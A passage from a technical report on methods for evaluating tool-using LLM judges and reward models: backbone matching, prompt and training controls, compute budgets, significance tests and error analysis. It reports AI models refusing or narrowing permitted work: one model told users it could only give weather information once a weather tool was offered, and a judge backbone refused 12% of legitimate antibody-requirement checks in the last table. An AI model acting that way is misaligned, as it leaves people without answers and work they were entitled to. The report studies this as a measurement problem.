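| Under 3B | Regression | Llama-3.2-1B, 67.8% | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 78.6% | 10.8 |
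| 3B to 6B | Regression | Llama-3.2-3B, 77.7% | Qwen2.5-3B, 80.8% | 3.1 |
| 6B and over | Regression | Llama-3.1-8B, 83.2% | Gemma-2-9B, 88.1% | 4.9 |

The paper's main claim is an improvement of up to 14% over the default. This must mean percentage points, because it matches the 14.3 in the top row, where the relative improvement would be 26%. The models in that row are also the least closely matched in size, since the Gemma model has 2.6 billion parameters and the Llama model has 1.2 billion. The comparison between the 3B models is fairer. Qwen2.5-3B scored 13.6 points higher than Llama-3.2-3B with the pairwise loss, despite being slightly smaller.

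With regression, the lead of Qwen2.5-3B over Llama-3.2-3B shrank to 3.1 points. A backbone's effect on the score therefore depends on the training method, so researchers can't measure it once and subtract it. The most extreme case is Falcon3-10B, which came third out of 40 with regression, at 85.9%, and near the bottom with the pairwise loss, at 57.7%. Ahrabian and colleagues found the pairwise method more prone to overfitting and instability, so some of its low scores may reflect training that went badly rather than a poor backbone.

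Two judges can share a pretrained model and still have different backbones. With regression, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.9% and Meta's chat version scored 83.2%. Tülu 3, another chat model made from the same original, scored 84.2% after fine-tuning on example answers, 81.6% after further training on preferences, and 80.2% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. To compare judges fairly, researchers have to name the exact released version, because "Llama 3.1 8B" could refer to any of these, and their scores span 11.3 points.

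Scores on general benchmarks can correct only roughly for differences between backbones. Ahrabian and colleagues found that many such scores correlate with reward-model performance at 0.8 or more, but the backbones that topped any one benchmark often didn't make the best reward models. Combining four benchmarks with the number of parameters gave better predictions, but they were still off by 3.2% on average. That is about the size of Gemini's entire gain from using tools in pairwise judging on PPE Correctness, so this correction would be too rough for measuring gains of that kind. Adding estimates of each model's pretraining data cut the error to 1.7%.

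The 40 models date from 2023 and 2024 and have all been superseded. Ahrabian and colleagues warn that a larger dataset might change how some of the models behave. None of the reward models used tools, so the study can't show which backbones benefit from tools. It does show that changing the backbone can produce differences as large as those papers report for tool-using judges.

### When the backbones can't match

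The best remedy is usually to port the baseline to the new judge's backbone. The developer should first check that the baseline reproduces its published score on its original backbone, because otherwise a bug in the copy will look like a weakness of the method. After the switch, anything that depends on the model needs new settings, including the prompt, the code that reads the verdict and the learning rate. If the developer spends a month tuning the new judge and an afternoon tuning the baseline, the comparison will reflect that difference in effort as well as the difference between the methods. A simple precaution is to try the same number of settings for every system, as Ahrabian and colleagues did with learning rates.

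Porting a method to one backbone doesn't show whether the result depends on that backbone. Running both methods on several backbones tests this, and it's worth the extra work for any general claim about tools. Xu and colleagues did part of this by training TIR-Judge on two models. In pairwise judging on PPE Correctness, TIR-Judge-Zero improved on plain Qwen3-4B by 15.9 points and on plain Qwen3-8B by 10.2. The method therefore helped at both sizes, but both models come from the same family. Adding a backbone from another developer would have tested the method better than adding a third Qwen3 model.

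Researchers should report results separately for each backbone. Gemini's pointwise gain of 5.2 points and Qwen3-8B's loss of 4.4 average to a gain of 0.4, which is far from either result. Researchers can make a general claim if every backbone gains, but if some lose, they should report which ones.

Some judges can't be moved to another backbone because they depend on a closed model or because their developers haven't released the weights or training data. Comparisons involving these judges should be limited to claims about whole systems. For example, TIR-Judge-Zero 8B agreed with the labels more often than J1-8B on PPE Correctness in 2025. That result is useful to someone choosing between the two, but it doesn't show that tools improve judges by 16.5 points. The same limit applies to surveys. You et al. combined published scores for five agentic judges with their own reproductions of the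 missing ones. A table like that can help a reader choose a system, but it can't isolate the effect of tools unless the backbones match. Comparisons of whole systems should also report cost and speed alongside accuracy, because a buyer gets those along with the backbone.

### Themis as a hard case

Findeis and colleagues tried to include Themis, the reward model that calls tools before it scores, among their baselines. Their own system runs on GPT-4o and similar closed models, but Themis cannot be ported to these because it needs an extra scoring layer and fine-tuning. They therefore ran Themis with its original, much smaller model on long factual answers, school mathematics, code, and chat and safety pairs.

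Themis agreed with the labels between 48.0% and 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, although it had reached 93.3% on its own test set. The cause is unclear. Themis's code tool expects unit tests with every item, which ordinary preference pairs don't include. When Themis called the tool on the mathematics and code pairs, it got nothing useful back. Findeis and colleagues also expected the smaller model to reduce accuracy somewhat, and they concede that their set-up may have contained mistakes.

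The missing tests can't fully explain the results, because Themis did no better on the long factual answers, where it had no code to test. Those answers run to several sentences, while Themis was trained on much shorter ones. Its training may therefore have been a poor fit for these evaluations, though a bug is also plausible.

Two more runs would have narrowed down the possible causes. If the same installation had scored far below 93.3% on Themis's original test set, that would have revealed a serious fault. Running the plain reward model with the same backbone on the new pairs would have shown whether tools made any difference there. If both models had scored about 50%, the backbone or the training data would be the more likely problem. If the plain model had scored 65%, the tools or how Themis used them would be suspect.

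The result is good evidence against expecting the downloaded Themis to work on general preference pairs, but it's very weak evidence against training a reward model to use tools. Findeis and colleagues put the result in an appendix with these reservations and invited others to improve on the comparison, which seems right. To test the idea on equal terms, someone could train a new version of Themis on an open model such as Qwen3-8B and run the Evaluation Agent's prompts on the same model. The backbones would then match, although this version of Themis would be a new system rather than the one from 2023.

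### Test items built on one model's mistakes

Even when every judge gets the same test items, the items can favour one backbone over another if one model's output was used to make them. Two of the sets that Findeis and colleagues built have this weakness: the hard GSM8k pairs, taken from problems that GPT-4o had failed, and the APPS pairs.

Selecting problems that one model has failed puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose models P and Q each solve 900 of 1,000 problems, and their failures are independent. If a researcher keeps only the 100 problems that P failed, Q will solve about 90 of them and look far better than P, although the two are equally good. Real models tend to fail on many of the same hard problems, so the gap would usually be smaller, but it wouldn't disappear.

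The tool gain measured on such a set may be too high or too low for the selected model. If P misread a problem, a script can't correct the misreading, so the tool may seem useless even though it might have helped Q. If P made an arithmetic mistake, a script may correct it, and the set contains far more of these mistakes than ordinary work would. GPT-4o's weak result on the hard GSM8k pairs is therefore poor evidence of how much a code interpreter would help another backbone, or even GPT-4o on ordinary problems.

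The APPS pairs have a different problem, since GPT-4 wrote every wrong answer and none of the right ones. Findeis and colleagues suspect self-enhancement bias, a preference for text similar to the judge's own, but all of their baselines used OpenAI models. The results could therefore also reflect a general preference for model-written code, which judges from any developer might share. Testing a Qwen or Gemini judge without tools would help separate the two explanations. If it scored well above 50%, self-enhancement would be the better explanation, and the large tool gains on APPS would be partly specific to GPT backbones. If it also scored below 50%, the cause would more likely be a stylistic difference that any judge can detect.

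Findeis and colleagues used a better design for their long factual answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote both responses to each of 100 prompts, and the researchers then changed one to three names, dates or numbers in one of them by hand, without altering the style. Because both responses read like the same model's work, a judge gains nothing by recognising which model wrote them.

The same approach would work for code and mathematics. A researcher can have a model attempt each problem several times, then pair one of its right answers with one of its wrong ones. Repeating this with models from several families, and reporting agreement for each combination of judge and answering model, would expose most of the remaining bias. If a GPT-based judge did badly only on pairs written by a GPT model, the cause would be that combination rather than the judge's general ability.

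## Separating the effect of tools from prompts, training data and compute

If two judges use the same backbone, the backbone can't explain a difference in their scores. But a developer who adds tools to a judge usually also rewrites the prompt, may train the model further, and nearly always lets it use more compute. Any of these changes can raise agreement as much as the tools do.

### What a longer prompt can do

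Findeis and colleagues also tested the Evaluation Agent on their pairs of long factual answers. Two of the baseline judges used GPT-4o without tools and differed only in their prompt (the short one or ArenaHard's) and in how the software extracted the verdict.

| Baseline prompt, GPT-4o | Agreement, baseline | Agreement, Evaluation Agent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 63% | 81% | +18 |
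| ArenaHard | 78% | 80% | +2 |

The longer prompt added 15 points without any searches. It also brought GPT-4o level with the three human annotators, who agreed with the labels in 76.8% of the cases where they didn't declare a tie.

Fact-checking appears to add 18 points in the top row but only 2 in the bottom row, almost entirely because the baselines differ. To save compute, Findeis and colleagues reused the same five runs of the agent for every baseline. The agent fell back on the baseline's verdict for at most 2.2% of the pairs in its target sets, so the agent's results hardly differ between the rows.

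Neither figure is a clean tool gain. The agent has its own final prompt, splits each answer into separate facts, and returns its verdict in a fixed data format. A developer could separate these effects by adding them one at a time:

1. Run the agent's final prompt on the two answers alone.
2. Add the list of separate facts, with the model's opinion of each from memory.
3. Replace those opinions with ratings based on search results.

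Only the last step measures the effect of search. The second step can matter a lot, since RewardAgent's factuality agent did better from memory than with Google. Findeis and colleagues recommend testing simpler configurations before adding tools, and ArenaHard's 78% supports this advice.

The rule for extracting a judge's verdict from its output can also affect the score. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) studied LLM judges that choose between two pieces of code. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small coding model, gave a verdict in the required format on about 99% of inputs. A general-purpose Qwen configuration did so on about 44%, and often kept writing until it ran out of context.

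Suppose a judge gives a readable verdict only 44% of the time, and 90% of those verdicts are right. If the software counts the rest as wrong, the judge scores about 40%. A new version with tools and a strict output format might score 90% just by making every verdict readable, even if the tools contributed nothing. Researchers can detect this by reporting the share of readable verdicts for every judge, and prevent it by giving the text-only control the same output format.

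### Training with and without tools

Training raises a similar problem, because a model that practises judging with tools also practises judging. Separating the two takes four versions of the judge:

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | A | B |
| Trained | C | D |

Many papers compare a model trained with tools (D) to the untrained model without tools (A), which combines the effects of training and tools. If C is the model trained in text alone, D − C gives the tool gain after training, and C − A gives the benefit of text-only training. If B is the untrained model with tools, (D − C) − (B − A) shows how much more useful the tools become once the model has trained with them.

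C should be a model trained without tools. Switching tools off in D takes less compute, but it tests a model that may have learned to rely on Python for counting and arithmetic. Ding and colleagues switched tools off in ARM-Thinker, which scored 64.6% with tools and 59.2% without. If a version trained only in text had reached 61%, the tool gain would have been 3.6 points instead of 5.4. It is unclear which method the AgentV-RL ablation used.

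Xu and colleagues trained a text-only control for TIR-Judge by disabling code execution during reinforcement learning and keeping the training data identical. Their results chart has no printed values, so the last column below gives only the direction of the difference. The other columns give the pairwise judging scores of Qwen3-8B and TIR-Judge-Zero 8B.

| Test | A: untrained, no tools | B: untrained, tools | D: trained, tools | Better after the same training |
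|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 73.8% | 72.0% | 76.6% | With tools |
| MATH | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% | With tools |
| GPQA (science) | 57.3% | 56.0% | 58.5% | With tools |
| MBPP-Plus (programming) | 57.8% | 54.3% | 68.8% | With tools |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% | With tools |
| RM-Bench chat | 78.6% | 77.5% | 80.1% | Text-only, slightly |
| RM-Bench safety | 88.6% | 88.3% | 93.9% | Text-only, slightly |

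The column for D shows the finished judge, while the text-only comparison covers a single round of reinforcement learning, so nobody can work out C from this table. Still, code execution lowered the score on three of the first five tests before training, and the judge with tools did better on all five after training. This is good evidence that the interpreter helps on checkable tasks and that the model has to learn to use it.

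The safety score rose by more than five points between A and D. Training probably accounts for the whole rise, because the text-only version scored slightly higher on that test than the version with tools. Bad tool results are unlikely to explain the text-only version's lead, since the reward formula discourages tool calls on safety and helpfulness prompts. The lead may be chance, or the model with tools may have had less practice at judging in words because it was also learning to write code.

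Two judges trained on the same data can still learn from different items. Suppose a text-only judge miscounts the words in a poem and so gives the wrong verdict in all eight attempts, while a judge with Python gets the count and the verdict right in three. TIR-Judge's training drops items with no right verdicts, so only the judge with Python learns from this one. This difference is arguably part of the tool's effect, since the tool made the item learnable. Comparing the two judges therefore measures what tools add during training as well as during judging.

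The choice of data may also favour the tools, since most of the training items are well suited to checking with code. Someone building the best text-only judge might choose a different mixture. A control trained on the same data therefore measures what the tools add with this training set, not whether tool-using judges are better than text-only ones in general.

The control covers only reinforcement learning. TIR-Judge-Distill was first trained on Gemini-2.5-Flash's traces, which include code. A fair control for Distill would be trained on Gemini's text-only traces for the same items, with the same filter for correct verdicts.

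The prompts also need to match. Xu and colleagues' pairwise prompt with Python tells the judge to ignore style unless it affects compliance, and suggests checks such as capital letters, word counts and calculation steps. The pairwise prompt without Python includes neither. If the text-only judges used that prompt, they lacked a useful checklist as well as Python. Giving them the same list, without the offer of Python, would remove this difference.

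### What extra compute buys without tools

A judge with tools normally uses more compute per verdict because it also plans its checks, writes the calls and reads the results. Some of its advantage may come from this extra compute. A fair comparison gives a judge without tools the same amount of compute to use in another way, such as longer reasoning or several votes.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, measured the effect of reasoning alone. They tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with and without thinking mode, in which the model reasons before giving its verdict. They also tried several ways of improving the judge with thinking mode off. The results below are for the 4B model, averaged over RewardBench's four categories. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations relative to the plain judge.

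| Method | Average accuracy | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Several verdicts combined | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Written rubric | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Thinking mode | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Thinking mode added 10.5 points with less than twice the compute. Most of the gain came from difficult chat comparisons, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.8%, and reasoning (mathematics and code), where it rose from 77.1% to 96.1%. A developer who added a Python interpreter and switched on thinking mode at the same time could easily have credited the interpreter with the 19-point gain on reasoning.

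The smaller models gained about as much, roughly 10 points each, but the gain wasn't uniform. Even with thinking, the 0.6B model stayed below 50% on difficult chat and on safety. The 4B model did better on safety with a rubric (95.3%) than with thinking (87.7%), so the best text-only alternative depends on the task. The relative compute for the reference-answer method appears to leave out the compute Claude used to write the references.

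Combining several verdicts helped surprisingly little, possibly because voting corrects only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. A majority of three is right 78.4% of the time if the judge has an independent 70% chance of being right on each attempt at every item, but only 70% of the time if the judge is always right on 70% of the items and always wrong on the rest. A judge that misreads the same sentence every time is closer to the second case. In the TALE experiments, however, a majority of ten verdicts improved agreement considerably, so developers have to test voting on their own judge.

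These results bear directly on TIR-Judge because Xu and colleagues left thinking mode off in its Qwen3 backbones. On RewardBench, TIR-Judge-Zero 8B scored 89.1% in pairwise judging, about the same as Jayarao and colleagues' 4B model with thinking and no tools. The half-point difference isn't meaningful, since the studies used different prompts and only Jayarao and colleagues presented every pair in both orders. Plain Qwen3-8B with thinking on is an obvious baseline for TIR-Judge, and the comparison would be most informative on PPE Correctness, where code helps more. Thinking might add less than 10 points there, because Xu and colleagues' text-only prompt already asks for a written reasoning step.

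Extra compute per verdict probably doesn't explain why TIR-Judge outperforms the other trained judges. Xu and colleagues report that code execution added no overhead at inference and that TIR-Judge was more efficient than its rivals. They attribute this to choosing training examples that favoured short traces with few tool calls. A text-only judge could learn from short traces too, so the efficiency comes from the training method rather than the interpreter.

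The Evaluation Agent's gain is harder to attribute to tools rather than compute. The agent's steps used most of the compute in Findeis and colleagues' experiments, and it beat ArenaHard by only two points on the long factual answers. They had already run the baselines with five random seeds, so taking the majority of the five ArenaHard verdicts on each pair would have given a stronger text-only baseline with no extra compute.

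### Matching the budgets

Counting only the tokens that a judge writes can understate how much compute tools use. Unless the system caches its earlier computation, the model has to process the whole trace again after each call. With a 2,000-token prompt and three calls that each add 500 tokens, the model processes 2,000, 2,500, 3,000 and then 3,500 tokens, or 11,000 in all, compared with 2,000 for a text-only judge. Many providers charge less for text that a model has already processed, so the price ratio depends on the service as well as the judge.

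Suppose a verdict costs $0.004 with tools, including search fees, and $0.001 without them. A fair comparison then gives the text-only judge four times its usual budget. That budget could cover a vote over four verdicts, longer reasoning, or judging each pair twice in each order and averaging the results. The developer should try these options on a separate set of labelled pairs and use the best one in the final comparison, because a badly chosen baseline makes the tools look better than they are.

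Testing both judges at several budgets is even better, because which judge wins may depend on the budget. At $0.001, the judge with tools may have to stop before it has checked anything, and the text-only judge will probably win. At $0.01, the text-only judge may have stopped improving while the judge with tools can still open another source.

Two judges that cost the same can differ in speed. A text-only judge can produce four votes in parallel, but a judge that refines its search queries has to wait for each result before writing the next query. In a training run that needs millions of verdicts, this delay may matter more than the price.

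### When the scaffold changes the ranking

Small changes to a judge's prompt can change which judge ranks higher. Zhao and colleagues kept the code under evaluation fixed and added one cue at a time to the judge's prompt, such as a claim of authority or an irrelevant detail. Accuracy tended to rise when the cue favoured the correct answer and often fell sharply when it favoured the wrong one. The largest change for a GPT-based judge was on unit tests, where a distracting cue lowered accuracy from 77.46% to 62.51%.

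A drop of 15 points can reverse a ranking. If a second judge scored 70% and lost only three points to the same distraction, it would go from seven points behind to more than four ahead. Zhao and colleagues found settings where the cues changed the order of the models. But they varied only the prompt and added cues that a careful developer would leave out, so their results don't show how often ordinary changes to a whole scaffold would change the order.

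*AJ-Bench*, also from 2026, gives a more direct example. On wide search tasks, tools appeared to raise GPT-5-mini's score by five points with the benchmark's own scaffold and to lower it by almost ten with ReAct.

Any claim about tools should be tested with at least two reasonable scaffolds. If the gain holds across them, it is less likely to depend on one lucky prompt. If it doesn't, the claim should specify the scaffold as well as the backbone.

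Tool results add text to the prompt, and extra text can change a judge's verdict even when it is irrelevant. A developer can test for this by giving the judge tool results of similar length from a different item. If agreement rises as much as it does with the item's own results, the content of those results did not cause the improvement.

### Counting the verdicts that changed

Even when the two judges differ only in their tools, the remaining gain could be due to chance. Both should assess the same items, so that evaluators can ignore those on which the judges agree.

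Suppose a developer tests a judge on 116 pairs, the size of the hard GSM8k set. It gets 72 right without tools and 76 right with them, a gain of 3.4 points. Tools changed 20 verdicts, 12 for the better and 8 for the worse:

| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right without tools | 64 | 8 |
| Wrong without tools | 12 | 32 |

McNemar's test uses only the 8 and the 12. It asks how often a split at least this uneven would occur if each changed verdict were equally likely to go either way, like 20 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 12 or more heads is

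P(X ≥ 12) = [C(20,12) + C(20,13) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 263,950 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.252

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to get k heads in 20 tosses. Tools could also have made the judge worse, so the two-sided test doubles this to a p-value of about 0.50. Useless tools would therefore produce a gain or loss this large about half the time.

The test is too small to show whether the tools help. An approximate 95% interval for the gain runs from −4 to +11 points. With 20 changed verdicts, the split would have to reach 15 to 5 before the p-value fell below 0.05. If a set ten times as large gave the same proportions, with 120 verdicts changed for the better and 80 for the worse, the gain would still be 3.4 points but the p-value would be about 0.006.

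Like the intervals described earlier, the p-value depends on the numbers of both improvements and losses. The same rise from 72 to 76 has a p-value of 0.125 with four improvements and no losses, but about 0.70 with 32 improvements and 28 losses.

The order of the responses adds more noise. When Jayarao and colleagues reversed the order, the 4B judge chose the same response 83.4% of the time without thinking and 91.3% of the time with thinking. Xu and colleagues report pairwise accuracy for a single random order, which is common practice but leaves some of the result to chance. If the better response happened to come first in 65 of 116 pairs, a judge that always picked the first response would score 56%.

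Running every pair in both orders removes the advantage a judge can get from favoring one position. A judge that always picks the first response then averages exactly 50%. Developers can also report the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders, which would be zero for this judge.

A judge that samples its words at random may give different verdicts on the same pair, and a search engine may return different pages. Running each judge several times with different seeds measures this variation. But five runs on 116 pairs aren't 580 independent tests, because a pair that is unusually easy for the judge will be easy in all five.

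For each pair, the developer can average each judge's results over all seeds and both orders, then subtract one judge's average from the other's, which gives 116 differences. The developer can then draw 116 of these at random with replacement, take the mean, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of those means gives an interval for the gain. If several pairs share a prompt, the developer should draw them as a group.

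Findeis and colleagues' error bars are standard deviations over five seeds, so they measure how much scores vary between runs and give little information about how much scores would vary with new pairs. The gains over different baselines also aren't independent, because they use the same agent runs. If the agent happened to score high in those five runs, all the gains are too large.

Testing on many benchmarks can also produce false positives. With 12 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Researchers can avoid this by naming their main comparison before they run the tests.

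### What to report

Outside researchers can make most of these checks if the developers release enough detail. In a related field, *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% had released random seeds or execution traces, which are needed to reproduce a run. Code alone is especially inadequate for a judge with tools, because a new run may retrieve different evidence.

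A report on a tool-using judge should state the following, for the text-only control as well:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Backbone and version | The exact release, the test date and the thinking mode |
| Prompt | The full text and the rule for reading verdicts |
| Tools | Versions and settings, with saved copies of search results |
| Call budget | The limits on calls and tokens, and what happens when the judge reaches them |
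| Training data | The items, the source of the labels and the number of training rounds |
| Extra models | Any other model that writes references, summarises evidence or adds a score |
| Cost | Tokens, tool fees and time per verdict |
| Per-item results | Every verdict and tool trace, for each order and seed |

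## Finding out why tools make a judge worse

A developer can use the verdict and tool trace for every item to look for the reason a judge lost accuracy when it got tools. Finding the cause first helps because the remedies can conflict. A judge that runs needless searches should make fewer calls, but one that accepts a bad first result may need to make more.

### Sorting the errors

The developer runs the judge with tools and its text-only control on the same items, then first examines the items that only the control got right. A sample of items that both got wrong is also useful. So are a few that only the judge with tools got right, because a faulty check can still lead to the right verdict by luck. Items with no readable verdict should be grouped separately, since the judging may have been sound and only the output failed.

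The reader then goes through each trace from the top and marks the first fault, because later faults often follow from it. For example, if a judge searches the web to add up a bill, the choice of tool causes both the useless search result and the bad verdict.

| Error | What it looks like in the trace | What may fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool not needed | The control was already right, and the call added nothing relevant | Keep such items away from the tools |
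| Wrong tool | The tool can't return evidence on the point that separates the responses | Narrow the conditions for running it, or add the missing tool |
| Bad call | An empty query, a missing input, a crash, or a script with a bug | Check the inputs, return the error and allow a retry, or train the judge to write better calls |
| Wrong or noisy result | The call was sound, but the page is out of date, about something else, or full of irrelevant text | Use better sources, shorter extracts or a second source |
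| Result ignored | The result is right, but the verdict contradicts it or repeats an opinion from before the call | Make the judge cite the result beside its verdict |
| Right result, wrong criterion | The judge uses a correct result to settle something the user didn't ask about | State the criterion again just before the verdict |

Reading a trace gives only a guess about the cause. To test the guess, the developer can change only the suspected fault, for example by replacing a noisy search result with a correct one, and rerun the item several times. If the verdict is still wrong, there must be another fault later in the trace. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on Themis by altering a weather report to see whether the score changed accordingly.

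Two people should sort the same sample separately, because some errors are hard to classify. If a script counts the wrong letter, the judge may have understood the instruction but made a bad tool call, or it may have misread the instruction.

### Thirty failures of the Evaluation Agent

Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of their system's errors by hand. All came from the chat and safety parts of RewardBench, which the tools weren't meant for. In each case the agent had used a tool and picked the wrong response in at least one run.

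In 9 of the 30, it had chosen the wrong tool. Some of these prompts were requests that a model should refuse, so the refusal was the better response. The agent checked the facts in both responses and preferred the one that was more accurate. In 18 of the 30, the verdict was wrong with or without tools. Six cases belong to both groups, which gives this breakdown:

| | Baseline right | Baseline also wrong |
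|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 3 | 6 |
| Other | 9 | 12 |

So tools can have caused at most 12 of these 30 failures, and the choice of tool explains only 3 of those 12. The other 9 had varied causes that Findeis and colleagues didn't classify. A better router alone wouldn't have fixed most of the 30. The sample also contains only failures, so we can't tell from it how often tools corrected a verdict on similar prompts.

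The refusal errors make sense given the router's questions. For the fact checker, the model has to decide whether the text contains facts a web search could check, whether it reads like a wiki page, whether it is a maths solution or a word count, and how likely a search is to help. None of these questions is about whether the request is dangerous. A detailed answer to a dangerous request may contain plenty of checkable facts, so it can easily qualify for fact-checking. The final prompt then instructs the model to take the tool output into account.

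Findeis and colleagues suggest adding a safety tool, such as a small classifier that detects requests a model should refuse, but they didn't build one. Safety data make up 740 of the 1,554 pairs in this test, so the tool could apply to nearly half.

### Little to gain, much to lose

The same system lost up to nine points on HumanEval, a set of simple coding tasks where GPT-4-class baselines already scored above 97%. Each programming language has 164 pairs, so a nine-point loss is about 15 pairs. A baseline above 97% gets at most about five pairs wrong, so tools could correct only those five but could introduce errors in any of the other 159.

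Findeis and colleagues suggest that noise from the code interpreter may be part of the cause, but they didn't test this. A little noise would be enough to hurt a strong baseline. Suppose the interpreter wrongly fails the better program in 10% of pairs, and the final model always accepts the result. Agreement then can't exceed 90%, seven points below a baseline of 97%. On the hard APPS problems, where the ArenaHard baseline scored 38%, an equally noisy tool could still improve agreement a lot.

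More generally, letting a tool overrule the baseline helps only if the tool is right in more than half of their disagreements. When the baseline is right 97% of the time, most disagreements will probably be the tool's mistakes. The developer can use labelled pairs to measure how often the tool is right when the two disagree, before deciding whether to return to the baseline. It would also help to give the final model the failed test, with its input and expected output, instead of only the code tool's conclusion.

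The agent can still help when the baseline is high, though. On short factual answers, where the baselines also did very well, it improved agreement slightly.

### A score far below chance

The largest drops in the TIR-Judge study are harder to explain. Xu and colleagues gave untrained models a Python interpreter and had them score one response at a time on two instruction-following test sets. Code should be particularly useful here because many of the instructions concern things a script can count.

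| Judge, pointwise | IFBench, no tools | IFBench, code | IFEval, no tools | IFEval, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2% | 44.1% | 55.2% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.9% | 27.1% | 57.4% | 34.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 51.6% | 53.0% | 63.9% | 73.5% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | – | 66.8% | – | 77.8% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the weak results of untrained models in general to their inability to write code reliably. They give no specific cause for these drops in the main text or the appendix.

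Ties alone can't be the cause, because each tie earns half a point. If every response on IFBench had a readable score, the worse response must have beaten the better one in at least 45.8% of pairs. Random mistakes wouldn't produce such a lopsided result.

Broken code doesn't seem to explain the 29-point drop either. The untrained model's syntax and format errors totaled less than 6%, far too few to account for it.

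Missing scores could explain the numbers if the researchers counted them as wrong, but the paper doesn't specify how they treated them. A pointwise judge has to score both responses in a pair, so the comparison fails if either score is missing. If the judge failed to score 30% of responses but was otherwise as accurate as before, its result on IFBench would be 55.9% × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 27.4%, which is very close to the actual figure. On IFEval, a 23% failure rate would be enough to explain the result.

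There is evidence against this explanation too. The format error rate is under 1%, although it may not include runs that stopped before reaching a score. Xu and colleagues report that Gemini sometimes hit the limit on tool calls and failed to finish, but they don't report this for Qwen3. In pairwise judging on IFEval, Qwen3-8B rose from 58.4% to 60.8% with the same interpreter, so the fault would have to be specific to the pointwise set-up.

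The cause is therefore unknown. The first check for a result like this is to count the missing scores, before reading any traces. If there are none, the next check is whether the software matched the scores to the right responses.

### Tools can do harm without a call

Offering a model a tool can change what it does even if it never calls the tool, so a judge's trace with no tool calls may differ from what the same judge would produce with text alone. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this effect in *When Tools Get in the Way*, but on models that answer questions, not on judges.

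They wrote 500 questions in ten subjects and gave each subject one tool that was related to the questions but didn't help answer them. For example, a model with a tool for looking up the current weather had to name the layer of the atmosphere that contains most weather. The models could choose whether to call the tool. The six models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without tools and 63.5% with the unnecessary tool available.

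| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unnecessary tool | Called the tool | Correct, tool and extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

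Flash-Lite lost 76 points but called the tool in fewer than 8% of trials. Without a tool, it correctly identified an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed. With the weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to answer. Llama's losses had more to do with needless calls.

The last column shows the effect of a short instruction that tools are optional and don't limit the model's general knowledge. The instruction recovered most of the lost answers but also discouraged some useful calls. On questions that needed the tool, GPT-OSS 20B called it 94.4% of the time before the instruction and 72.4% afterwards, and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%.

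Paturi and colleagues ran each question once and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark the answers. Neither limitation is likely to explain drops of 34 points or more. But the models tested are fairly old, and two of the six were almost unaffected, so we can't use the results to predict what a current judge would do. A judge is also prompted to give a verdict, which may make it harder for the model to decline.

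Still, there is some evidence of a similar problem in judging. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o tools along with the ArenaHard prompt, it often stopped following the output format, so the software couldn't extract a verdict. A penalty for needless calls, like the one in TIR-Judge's training, wouldn't catch failures that involve no call. To detect those, the developer has to compare the judge with a control that has no access to the tool.

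Earlier tool calls in the same conversation can also affect a model's answers. Paturi and colleagues repeated the questions after the model had used the tool for a task that suited it. Of the 1,056 answers that had gone wrong when the tool became available, 410 were right again, but 232 answers that had stayed right were now wrong. A judge should therefore start each item in a fresh conversation, or its verdict may depend on the previous item.

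### The right number for the wrong question

One of the hard GSM8k pairs concerns a lemon tree that costs $90 to plant and brings in $7.50 a year after expenses. The user wants to know how many years it will take before the owner starts earning money. Both responses correctly divide 90 by 7.5 and get 12. One gives 12 as its answer. The other, which is labelled as better, answers 13 because the owner only breaks even in year 12.

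A script that repeats the division returns 12, which appears to support the wrong response. A better script for the division wouldn't help, because the judge first has to decide what "starts earning" means.

In *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?*, Alpman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) address this type of error with a judge prompt. Before each verdict, the judge must copy out the exact requirement, so that it doesn't apply the threshold from a neighbouring one. It must also give a number from a tool call and reach a verdict that agrees with that evidence.

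One study compared LLM judges with ordinary programs on ten antibody-design tasks. Each task has three or four strict requirements, such as keeping a protein sequence the same length or changing it only where the surrounding fluid can reach. Each judge had to mark 1,900 pairs of a design and a requirement as pass or fail.

| Judge's backbone | Violations caught | Reported violations that were real | Refused |
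|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 94.6% | 0% |

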